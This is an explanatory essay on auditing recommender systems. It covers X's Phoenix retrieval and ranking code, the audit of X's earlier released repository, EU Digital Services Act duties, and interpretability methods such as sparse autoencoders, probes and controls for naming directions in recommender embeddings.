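Posts from accounts a viewer follows come from a store of recent posts. Phoenix finds posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, using two networks called "towers". One turns the viewer into a vector, and the other does the same for each post. X's software then picks the posts whose vectors have the highest dot products with the viewer's. Both vectors have length one, so the dot product is also the cosine of the angle between them. For a viewer at (0.8, 0.6), a post at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96, a post at (1, 0) scores 0.8, and a post at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. If the software picks only two posts, the third never reaches the ranking stage.

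According to *Phoenix*, X's guide to the model, the viewer's vector depends on the viewer's ID and a list of recent posts they reacted to. For each post, the network receives the post's ID, its author's ID, what the viewer did (such as liking or replying) and where in the app they did it.

The vector for a candidate post depends on even less. *The Two-Tower Retrieval Model*, an annotated reading of the code before the May update, shows that the network receives only the IDs of the post and its author, not the post's text or pictures. The files X released in May fit this description, since they contain tables of vectors for users, posts and authors but no text encoder.

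In Phoenix, IDs share a table of learned vectors. A hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles an ID, converts each ID into a row number in that table. The released model uses two hash functions per ID and a table of a million rows for posts. With 100 million posts, at least a hundred unrelated posts would share each row, though very few would share both their rows with another post. When a post is seconds old, nobody has reacted to it, so its own rows reflect only the other posts that share them. The only relevant information in its vector then is about its author.

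These are ID embeddings, so changing a test post's topic from football to tax has no effect at this step. As with films, an auditor has to vary who reacts to the post.

X analyses what posts say in a separate service called Grox, which is included in the May release. Grox classifies posts by topic and looks for spam and rule violations. X's guide describes the Phoenix code as representative of the internal model except for how X scales it up, so the live system probably also used IDs in May. It may have changed since. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that in October X added a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end. X did not disclose how much this model influences the feed.

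### What disappears with hand-made features

In its overview of the second repository, X (2026) states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that somebody defined, such as the reputation score in the first repository. That score starts from an account's PageRank $r$, a measure of how well connected the account is in the network of follows, and converts it to a number between 0 and 100:

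$$\text{reputation} = 130 + 5.21\,\ln r,$$

rounded and cut off at both ends, with a later penalty for accounts that follow many more people than follow them. An account with $r$ = 0.0000001 gets 46, and ten times the PageRank adds 12 points. The code also gives verified accounts the highest possible starting weight. People can read all this and argue about whether it is fair.

X's paid blue checkmark shows how an auditor can check less as such rules disappear. The March 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with the checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 the multipliers were gone, but the author's checkmark was one of the inputs to the ranking model. An auditor with access to that model could switch the input off and compare the scores. The inputs that X lists for the May 2026 version of Phoenix don't include the checkmark, so an auditor can't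 run that test. As with Facebook's audience tool, removing a field doesn't remove the patterns that go with it, so if paying authors' posts still did better, the advantage could be in the vectors for those authors. It could also come from what they post.

In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI similarly argues that preferences for right-wing extremist content are now built into the trained model, because such content attracts many reactions. This is plausible, since Phoenix learns to predict reactions, but an auditor can't confirm or refute it from the published code.

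People still choose one important part of the ranking by hand. For each post that gets through retrieval, Phoenix predicts the probability of various actions, and X adds them up:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i).$$

Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter, counted 22 weighted actions in the May code. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reported that X had redacted the weights in January. The best available figures for the current weights come from one user's reading of the code, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, from around the start of December 2026. He gives 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for tapping "not interested". At those weights, a 10% chance of a like adds 0.071 points to a post's score, and a 0.2% chance of "not interested" subtracts 0.111. By his account, the penalty was 43.2 in August, so an audit of these weights can go out of date within weeks.

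Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates, so an auditor who sees a post's predicted probabilities change can rule out the other posts in the batch as the cause.

### Walking backwards from the timeline

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the first repository as it stood after the 2025 update. They chose it because X's help pages refer to it, and they had started before the second one appeared. Their findings therefore describe the older design and may not hold for the current feed.

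The repository has about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read from start to finish. Bekavac and Mayer began with the code that assembles the timeline and followed each decision back to whatever produced it. They set aside any code that the feed never calls. They continued until they reached either a complete explanation or a dead end, where running code depends on something X hasn't released. They put each component into one of four classes:

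| Class | What an auditor can read | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The formula for the reputation score |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The reduction for posts by strangers |
| III: interface only | That the code calls an outside system, and what comes back | Grok's labels |
| IV: opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

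They illustrate the classes with a reply by a paying author, shown to someone who doesn't follow that author. The requirement that the reply be less than 48 hours old is in class I. The author's checkmark, the reply's similarity to the viewer's interests and any Grok labels are in class III because they come from outside services. So do 15 probabilities predicted by Navi, the main ranking model. The code combines these using unpublished weights, then multiplies the result by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. That leaves 0.5625 of the original score, unless X has replaced these default values. An auditor can read every rule about age and duplicates, but not what determines which of two recent, eligible posts ranks higher.

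The repository still contains 2023 code that reads 36 settings defined nowhere in the current version. If Bekavac and Mayer had not skipped code that never runs, they would have reported on mechanisms that the 2025 feed no longer uses, such as a rule that let verified authors' posts reach strangers more easily.

### Thirteen dead ends

| What is missing | Dead ends |
|---|---|
| Models and scores | The Navi model; the Phoenix model; the services that supply interest-similarity scores; the data and settings behind the reputation score |
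| Grok | The prompts and model that produce its labels; the definitions of the labels; the codes for its topic categories |
| Lists and products | How X selects evergreen posts; how it fills an index of evergreen videos; who assigns the verification marks other than the blue one; the code for the video carousel |
| Settings | The values of 30 ranking weights; the switches that turn whole components on or off |

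All 30 weights have a published default of 0.0. With those values, every post's weighted sum would be zero, so the published code can't reproduce anyone's feed. The code limits the values X can give each weight. The weight for reporting a post can only be zero or negative, and the five for dwell time, meaning how long someone stays on a post, can only be zero or positive. But 22 of the others can be anything from −10,000 to 10,000, so for most actions an auditor can't tell whether X rewards or penalises them.

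X could quickly close some of these gaps by publishing a list of weights, as it did for the second repository in August 2026. Publishing the Navi model, by contrast, would still leave the problem of interpreting it, because an auditor who had every number in the model would need probes and interventions to find out what it had learned.

### 145,000 communities without names

One part of the first repository, SimClusters, sorts some 20 million accounts into about 145,000 communities, and an account can belong to more than one. The software describes viewers and posts by how strongly they are linked to each community, then scores how well a viewer and a post match by taking the dot product of their descriptions. Suppose a viewer has 0.8 for community 41,207 and 0.6 for community 9, and a post has 0.5 for community 41,207 and 0 for community 9. The score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and all of it comes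 from community 41,207.

That is more than an auditor could learn from a rotated film vector, where no single number has a fixed meaning. But the repository doesn't describe what the members of any community have in common. Community 41,207 might be birdwatchers, people who share a political view, or people who followed the same few accounts for unrelated reasons.

The release doesn't define any of Grok's labels, although they look much easier to understand. When X switches this component on, each post gets 13 pieces of information, including whether Grok labels it as spam, gory, violent or "low quality", a score for "slop", and a political inclination such as left, right or neutral. Four filters can remove posts based on these labels, and the ranking model also uses them as inputs. Without definitions, nobody outside X can know what "low quality" covers, even though a post can lose its audience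 because of that label.

Bekavac and Mayer warn that a label's name is weak evidence of its criteria. They give the example of Meta's personal agent, Muse, whose "safety blocklist" of web addresses includes the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. According to a comment in X's code, the political label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input that uses it. However, the software can log how many left, right and neutral posts it served to each viewer. This logging is off by default, and the code doesn't show who would use the logs.

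The published code alone is not enough to audit either the embeddings or the labels properly, and the labels are more likely to mislead because readers will assume that "spam" has its usual meaning. With more access, the labels are easier to audit because the auditor can use that usual meaning to judge errors. Given a sample of labelled posts, the auditor can ask people whether they agree with the labels and check whether the mistakes fall more heavily on one political side. X could reply that it defines spam differently, but it would then have to state its definition.

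The clusters have no such standard. An account about trains in a community of birdwatchers is an error only if the community was supposed to be about birds, and nobody has specified that. Naming all 145,000 communities would also take one person about 12 years of full-time work, at ten minutes each. Without names, an auditor can still take a sample of people whose religion or health is known and check whether those who share a religion or health condition are concentrated in particular communities. This would detect a proxy for religion or health even if nobody could say what else the community's members shared.

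If an auditor runs Grok again on the same post, it may assign a different label, a disadvantage that clusters may not have. X stores the first label, so the auditor needs that label as well as the model.

X has begun to disclose some information about its labels. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* describes a page called Under the Hood, where users in a pilot can see and download labels that might limit the reach of their account or recent posts. According to Mick, X has also published what some labels do. For example, a post labelled as fishing for replies gets no credit for predicted replies. X keeps the systems that use Grok to predict rule violations private, saying this stops spammers from evading them. So a user may learn that a label exists and what it does, but not why they got it. Researchers could collect downloads from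 volunteers and have people check the labels, although the volunteers wouldn't represent all users.

### What European law asks for

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create, such as harm to elections, public health or minors (Article 34), and reduce them (Article 35). The Act names the design of recommender systems as a factor in these risks. Article 27 requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, and Article 38 requires the largest ones to offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling. Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of a recommender's design and logic, and gives vetted researchers access to non-public data they need to study systemic risks. The Act doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in Article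 40 that excludes it.

X published its code voluntarily, and publishing it doesn't meet these duties. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included failures in its public advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. The decision didn't concern ranking.

It isn't obvious how to state a "main parameter" when a dot product decides which posts a viewer could see. "We show you posts whose vectors point in the same direction as yours" is accurate but useless to a user. X could more usefully describe the inputs and goals in plain language: "We look at which posts you reacted to and who wrote them, and we count a predicted 'not interested' as heavily as 79 predicted likes." This would help a user decide which button to press.

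In a preliminary finding against TikTok, the Commission objected that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something, as Society for Computers and Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains. The objection didn't depend on interpreting any vectors. The Commission suggested changes such as dropping viewing time as a signal, and TikTok can still respond.

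Such a description leaves out which posts the system treats as similar. If the vectors grouped posts by their readers' illnesses, X's sentence about inputs and goals would still be true, and a user who read it wouldn't learn of the grouping. X may not know about it either unless it has checked. A platform can already state its inputs and weights in plain language, but it can state what information its vectors capture only after someone has tested them.

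The evergreen list shows that vectors aren't always the obstacle for an auditor. The list contains posts and videos that X selects for extra routes into people's feeds, though these routes are off by default in the published code. Bekavac and Mayer think the selection would plausibly count as a main parameter if X used these routes. X could explain in a sentence or two how it makes the selection.

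### Reading code or testing outputs

Auditors usually study what people see instead of reading the code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, of which only one inspected source code directly, and that one wasn't about a recommender.

Output tests can establish effects that reading code cannot. In an experiment described by Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology, researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the For You feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that switching on the For You feed made political opinions more conservative, and that the effect persisted after people returned to the chronological feed. Because the assignment was random, this is strong evidence that the feed caused the change, but it is weaker evidence about today's feed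 because X has rewritten the system.

Such a test also doesn't identify which part of the system is responsible. A political skew could come from the retrieval step, the weights, an advantage for paying authors or a hand-picked list, and each would need a different remedy. Changing the weight on likes won't help much if the skew arises in retrieval, where the dot product determines which posts reach the ranking stage. The source of the skew also matters legally, because a platform has less protection for its own design choices than for what its users post.

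Outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the January release "redacted" and said it gave a pretence of transparency. X let outside specialists review the August code before publication, but reviewing code doesn't show what the live system runs. Musk promised in July to invite third parties to check it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), but it isn't clear whether this has happened. Auditors could partly check the live system if X gave them the predicted probabilities and final scores for a sample of real requests. They could then recalculate the scores with the published weights and compare them with X's.

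Bekavac and Mayer want to combine the two methods, using code to work out what to ask for and outputs to measure the effects. These are the main things they would request:

- Grok's prompts, the definitions of its labels, its accuracy on each label and a sample of stored labels
- the values of the weights and switches that X actually uses, including those in experiments
- the ranking model's scores for matched posts with the author's checkmark switched on and off
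- the criteria for evergreen posts and videos, with a sample of what X selected
- a record of which systems use the logs of political labels
- a list of which code runs, and releases that keep step with the live system

The May 2026 release includes a small working copy of Phoenix with its learned numbers, so an auditor can examine its vectors. X trained the copy on the same kind of live data as the production model and supplied about 537,000 sports posts to try it on. An auditor can change a made-up user's history and see which posts the model retrieves. But the sample identifies posts only by number, so the auditor has to look them up on X to find out what they are about. The copy is also smaller than the production model and no longer updated, so a direction that someone labels in it may not exist in the production model.

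To find out what the live vectors capture, auditors would also need a dated sample of those vectors, the posts they represent, and the membership of the SimClusters communities if X still uses them. Users' vectors, like document vectors, would need the same protection as the records they were computed from.

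## Shopping recommendations: naming and editing directions in the vectors

An auditor who obtained a sample of X's vectors would still have to work out what they contain. Researchers have studied this problem with shopping, film and music data, where they can check their answers against categories and genres. They take vectors that a recommender learned only from behaviour, search for directions that respond to one kind of product or customer, and name each direction. This easily produces plausible names, but researchers need several further tests to show that a name is right.

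### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that depend on how the vectors are spread out. If the vectors rotate, the directions rotate with them and still pick out the same products. Its encoder turns a vector $u$ into a list of amounts $w$, most of them zero. Its decoder then adds up those amounts of the learned directions to rebuild the vector. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, use a simple version:

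$$w = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eu + b), \qquad \hat u = Dw, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \hat u - u\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $D$ is one direction, scaled to length one. Training fits $E$, $b$ and $D$. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises large amounts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

An autoencoder can have more directions than the vector has numbers. Suppose each product has a vector of two numbers, and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild a product at (0.6, 0.8) exactly by adding 0.6 of the first direction and 0.8 of the second, or by using 1.0 of the third alone. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalties are 0.14 and 0.10, so using the third direction alone gives the lower loss. If many products lie near (0.6, 0.8), keeping a direction for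 them lowers the total penalty.

Someone might then look up the products with the largest amounts of the third direction, find that they are all sandals, and label the direction "sandals". The loss contains no product names or categories, so this label is a guess that needs testing.

### Fifty directions in Amazon Fashion

Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, tried this on about 9 million ratings of fashion products on Amazon. They counted every rating, even a bad one, as a sign of interest, and used matrix factorisation to give each product a vector of 20 numbers. They then used a Matryoshka autoencoder to rewrite these vectors using 50 directions. It is trained so that the first five directions give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves, then the first ten, and so on up to 50. This encourages early directions to be broad and later ones to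 be specific.

Training did not use product categories. After training, the researchers gave a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, the names and categories of the 25 products that responded most strongly to each direction, and asked it to label the direction. The first 22 directions got broad labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", and the last 14 got the most specific labels.

Alfasi and colleagues take this pattern as evidence of a hierarchy in the vectors, but their prompt may have produced some of it. They told the model to answer "No clear concept" only if it could find no stable theme, and to add a specific subtype whenever a label resembled an earlier one. If they labelled the directions in order, the later labels would tend to be more specific whatever the directions contained.

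Six directions had labels related to women's products. For 50 randomly chosen users, the researchers multiplied the amounts of these six directions by 1.5 or 0.5 and compared the top 50 recommendations.

| | Women's products | Men's products | Overlap with the original list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 53% | 31% | 100% |
| Amounts × 1.5 | 54% | 30% | 97% |
| Amounts × 0.5 | 52% | 32% | 97% |

The shares moved in the expected directions, and the share of women's products kept rising gradually as the multiplier increased to 16. But one percentage point is half a product in a list of 50. The researchers don't report editing six randomly chosen directions for comparison, so it isn't clear how unusual a shift of this size is. They also say they applied the edit to users' vectors, although they trained the autoencoder only on products. This mismatch may have weakened the effect.

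Their other evidence is a coherence score. For each direction, they take the products that respond strongly, compute the cosine similarity of every pair, and average the results, giving more weight to the products that respond most strongly. The scores ran from about 0.08 to 0.20. But the cosines come from the same 20-number vectors that the autoencoder splits up, so swapping the product names for random codes wouldn't change the scores. The researchers also chose the autoencoder's settings to make this score as high as possible.

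The score therefore measures whether a direction picks out products that are close together in the recommender's vectors. It isn't independent evidence that the direction means anything. Alfasi and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures geometry, and give the example of a direction that has a consistent women's clothing label but one of the lowest scores. An independent check would compare the products' photographs, or ask people who haven't seen the vectors.

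### Seventy-five patterns with known answers

To check whether an autoencoder finds the right directions, researchers need data where they already know them. Kozaczuk and colleagues, who work at Amazon, got such data by inventing the customers. Their paper, for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, starts from a simple observation about averages. Suppose a user's vector is the average of the vectors of everything she bought, and 70% of her purchases fit a "dog lover" pattern and 30% a "new parent" pattern. Her vector is then roughly 0.7 times the typical dog lover's plus 0.3 times the typical new parent's. In general,

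$$u \approx \sum_k w_k d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the average vector for pattern $k$ and $w_k$ is its share of the user's purchases. This is the kind of sum that a sparse autoencoder tries to recover.

They defined 75 patterns, gave each of 100,000 users a mixture of two to six of them, and had a language model write the purchase histories, with some unrelated orders added. A pattern counted as recovered if one of the learned directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its true direction. The table compares the autoencoder with FastICA, which looks for statistically independent directions, and with K-means, which sorts users into clusters. All vectors in this comparison had 256 numbers.

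| Method | Patterns recovered, vectors from product names | Patterns recovered, vectors from a trained recommender | Match to users' true mixtures, trained recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 100% | 97% | 0.58 |
| FastICA | 95% | 59% | 0.53 |
| K-means | 79% | 52% | 0.45 |

The first column provides little evidence about vectors learned from behaviour. The researchers made its vectors by running each product's name through a text encoder and averaging the results for each user, so dog beds and dog food were close together from the start because of their names.

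The second test addresses most of this objection. The researchers trained a recommender on the sequences of purchases, without the text encoder, and the autoencoder still recovered 73 of the 75 patterns. It was less accurate at estimating how much of each pattern a user had, with an average match of 0.58, compared with 0.78 for the best possible linear method. The purchase histories also still depended on the language model's output about what dog lovers buy. The test shows that an autoencoder can find such patterns when customers are mixtures of them, but real shoppers may not be.

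### Searching for customers in plain language

For real data, Kozaczuk and colleagues used 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 American consumers who had answered a survey. They built the users' vectors from counts of product categories, trained an autoencoder with 512 directions, and had a language model label each direction from examples of users for whom it was and wasn't active. When someone searches for new parents, for instance, a second language model rates each label's relevance to the query, and the software ranks users by how active the relevant directions are for them.

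The researchers measured success by lift, which is the number of correct users among those ranked highest, divided by the number expected by chance. For example, if 226 of the 4,373 users were new parents, chance would put about 11.7 of them in the top 226, so a lift of 5 would mean about 58. For the two life events tested, having a baby and moving home, average lift was 5.3 with the autoencoder, 4.8 with FastICA and 2.1 with a search that compared the query directly with the names of categories people had bought. For six interests, such as gardening and coffee, the figures were 1.93, 1.86 and 1.39.

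The life-event result is the most informative because the correct answers came from the survey, independently of the vectors. But the autoencoder's lead over FastICA depends partly on the labels. When a different language model named the directions from one training run, the lead on life events shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03. On film data, the autoencoder and K-means gave similar lifts.

A company could use this search much like Facebook's Lookalike Audiences, but without uploading a list of customers. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that the search makes sensitive facts, such as recent life events, easier to infer. Named directions could also help a company find and remove such information.

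### Keeping the predictions intact

An autoencoder can rebuild a vector almost perfectly and still change the recommendations. Suppose a product is at (1, 1) and a user is at (3, 0), so the score, which is their dot product, is 3. Reconstructions of the product at (0.9, 1) and (1, 0.9) are equally close to the original, but the first gives a score of 2.7 and the second gives 3.

Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, therefore added a term to the loss that compares predicted preferences:

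$$\text{reconstruction loss} = \alpha\,\lVert \hat e - e\rVert^2 + \beta\,\text{average of } (\hat y - y)^2$$

Here $e$ is a user's or product's vector and $\hat e$ is its reconstruction, while $y$ is the recommender's original score for a user and a product and $\hat y$ is the score from the reconstructed vectors. The new term also has the advantage of using scores, which stay fixed under the rescalings that can change the similarity of two films. Without this term, the reconstructed top-30 lists matched the originals poorly. A very large $\beta$ helped little more and made the amounts less sparse.

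Some of the 22 directions in the film-rating vectors, which had 20 numbers each, matched genres well. In the matrix factorisation model, the 50 films that scored highest on the "Comedy" direction were all comedies, and the top 50 for "Horror" and "Sci-Fi" also all belonged to those genres. The share of matching films was 60% for "Action", 52% for "Crime" and 48% for "Animation". Another direction tracked popularity rather than any genre.

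These percentages are better evidence than a coherence score, because the genre tags come from outside the vectors. But a language model chose the labels after seeing each direction's strongest films, so a fairer test would leave those films out. A high percentage is also weaker evidence when the genre is common, because even a random selection would include many films of that genre.

### Starting from the word

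Google's method for films begins with a word and looks for a matching direction. Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, call a property such as "funny" or "violent" a soft attribute, because no official list says which films have it and people disagree. They collected films that users had tagged with the word, and films that the same users had tagged only with other words. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart from vectors the recommender had learned from ratings alone:

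$$P(\text{tag} \mid \text{film}) = \sigma(c \cdot v)$$

Here $v$ is the film's vector and $c$ is the concept activation vector, which lists the classifier's weights. The classifier is a linear probe, and its weights also serve as a direction. If a user asks for something funnier, the system can move her vector along the direction for "funny".

Two people may agree that one film is more violent than another, but only one of them may call the first film violent. A second version therefore compares films only within each user's own tags and learns to rank the tagged film higher. Across 164 common tags, it ordered 80% of these pairs correctly, and 82% when the researchers looked for directions inside the network instead of in the final vectors.

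The inner layers also help with a limitation of dot products. If violence is a straight direction in the final vectors, a user's predicted rating can only rise or fall steadily along it, so the model can't represent someone who likes moderately violent films best. People also use some words in different senses, such as "funny" for slapstick or for political satire, so Göpfert and colleagues developed a way to find separate directions for different groups of users.

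The researchers expected a recommender to represent a tag only if it helps predict what many people like. They tested this with an artificial tag for films from odd-numbered years, and the method did barely better than chance, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Recommender System Breakthrough Detects Semantic Intent*. The tag is a useful control because presumably nobody chooses films that way. The result also suggests that a direction for "violent" reflects how violence affects people's choices, which isn't quite the same as how much violence a film contains.

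### Good labels for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. A language model described what each direction responded to, then used that description to predict where in a text the direction would respond. In many settings, these predictions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

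The descriptions of the random networks' directions may well have been accurate. A random network still preserves some of its input's structure, so a direction can respond reliably to one word even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that directions from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, a difference that the usual scores did not reflect.

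This problem applies most directly to vectors that a network computes from product names or photographs. ID embeddings are random numbers before training, so a better comparison for them is a recommender trained on a shuffled purchase log, which keeps each product's popularity but randomizes the combinations.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In their strongest baseline, each direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

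| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few directions | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A cosine of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so these autoencoders did learn something. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues also tested four designs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four explained 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the common ones. The researchers use these results to criticize the tests and don't reject sparse autoencoders altogether.

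Kozaczuk and colleagues reply that random directions do well mainly when there are very many of them. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 directions for every number in the vector. In the synthetic shopping data, the partly random autoencoder did about as well as the trained one only when the vectors were very short compared with the number of directions. The Amazon researchers used four directions per number for the real shopping and film data, so they left out the partly random baseline there.

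This answer is reasonable, and it also helps the other two studies, which used 2.5 directions per number or fewer. But the evidence for it comes from customers invented to fit the theory. Running the same baseline on the real purchases would have tested the answer more directly.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a linear probe predicts from product vectors, with 90% accuracy, whether a product is for women. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and subtracted its accuracy:

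$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on arbitrary labels}$$

If the probe also gets 85% with arbitrary labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and its 90% is much less impressive.

In their language tests, each word had the same arbitrary label wherever it appeared, so a probe could memorise the labels in training and use them in the test. This doesn't transfer directly to a shop, because if every product appears only once, no probe can predict arbitrary labels for products it hasn't seen, and the control will look reassuring whatever the vectors contain.

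An auditor can instead give each brand one arbitrary label. As a second control, the auditor can shuffle the real labels among products of the same brand. If the probe does equally well after this shuffle, it has probably learned only which brands sell mostly to women. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control on language models, grouping hidden states by position rather than products by brand.

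Researchers disagree about how much selectivity shows. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, accuracy on arbitrary labels dropped substantially with a random language model, so this accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that predicting arbitrary labels is unlike a real language task, because the best way to do well is to memorise them.

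As with a film's genre, a recommender may make no use of a property that a probe predicts perfectly. Suppose a shop computes vectors from photographs, with black shoes at (1, 1) and white shoes at (1, −1), and its customers are at (2, 0) and (3, 0). A probe can predict the colour from the second number every time, but each customer's score is the same for both colours.

Amnesic probing checks whether a model uses a property by removing that property and measuring the effect on the output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to the language model BERT and found no correlation between how well a probe predicted a property and how important that property was for the model's task.

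### When an edit works and the label is wrong

Adding an amount $\alpha$ of almost any direction $d$ to a product's vector changes the recommendations, because the product's score for a user at $u$ changes by $\alpha\,(u \cdot d)$, even if $d$ is random. An edit can therefore show that a direction affects the output without showing that its label is correct. The edit supports the label only if the resulting change matches what that label predicts better than what alternative labels predict.

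Suppose a direction labelled "women's clothing" actually responds to products that people buy as presents, and most presents in this shop are women's products. Strengthening the direction will raise the share of women's products, as it would if the label were correct. To test whether "presents" is a better label, an auditor should look at products that fit only one of the two, such as men's watches, which people often buy as presents, and women's work boots, which they rarely do. If the watches rise in the recommendations and the boots fall, "presents" is the better label.

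In the Amazon Fashion study, weakening the six directions made bras, lingerie and flat shoes less common, and jeans and sportswear more common. Alfasi and colleagues conclude that the directions capture preferences for particular kinds of women's clothing rather than gender in general. Kozaczuk and colleagues found that some directions in their film data tracked how much people watched rather than their taste. A search for fans of a certain kind of film could still succeed using such a direction, because people who watch hundreds of films have usually seen a few of that kind.

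Arviv and colleagues strengthened one direction in Bob Dylan's vector until he appeared in the top 30 for people who listen mainly to metal, contemporary pop or electronic music. The edit worked by making the vector misleading, since neither his music nor who had listened to it had changed. A company could sell this kind of promotion, and someone checking only the catalogue and the listening log would find nothing wrong.

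### A test sequence for an auditor

Suppose a shop tells an auditor that one direction in its vectors means "women's clothing" and that weakening it makes recommendations less gendered. With access to the vectors and the model, the auditor could test both claims in five steps.

1. Predict. People who haven't seen the direction's strongest products sort a few hundred other products into women's clothing and everything else. The auditor checks whether the direction separates the two groups, including awkward cases such as women's work boots.
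2. Compare with a random baseline. The auditor repeats the first step with random directions, a partly random autoencoder and vectors from a shuffled purchase log. For a probe, the auditor adds the two brand controls. If the shop's direction does no better than these, the label has little support.
3. Edit. Before changing anything, the auditor writes down how the recommendations should shift and by how much. The auditor then edits the direction at several strengths, and does the same with 100 random directions. If 30 of those move the share of women's products as far, the shop's edit is nothing special.
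4. Check side effects. Rebuilding vectors with an autoencoder can change recommendations by itself, so the auditor compares the edited lists with both the original lists and the rebuilt but unedited ones. The auditor also checks price, popularity and accuracy, separately for different groups of customers. An edit could lower the average share of women's products while removing maternity wear from the lists of customers who need it.
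5. Repeat on new data. The auditor runs the first four steps again on later purchases, and once more after the shop has retrained the recommender and the autoencoder. Direction 41 may then respond to something else, so the auditor has to look for the new direction by the products that respond to it. There may be none to find, as happened with most directions in the model of hospital records.
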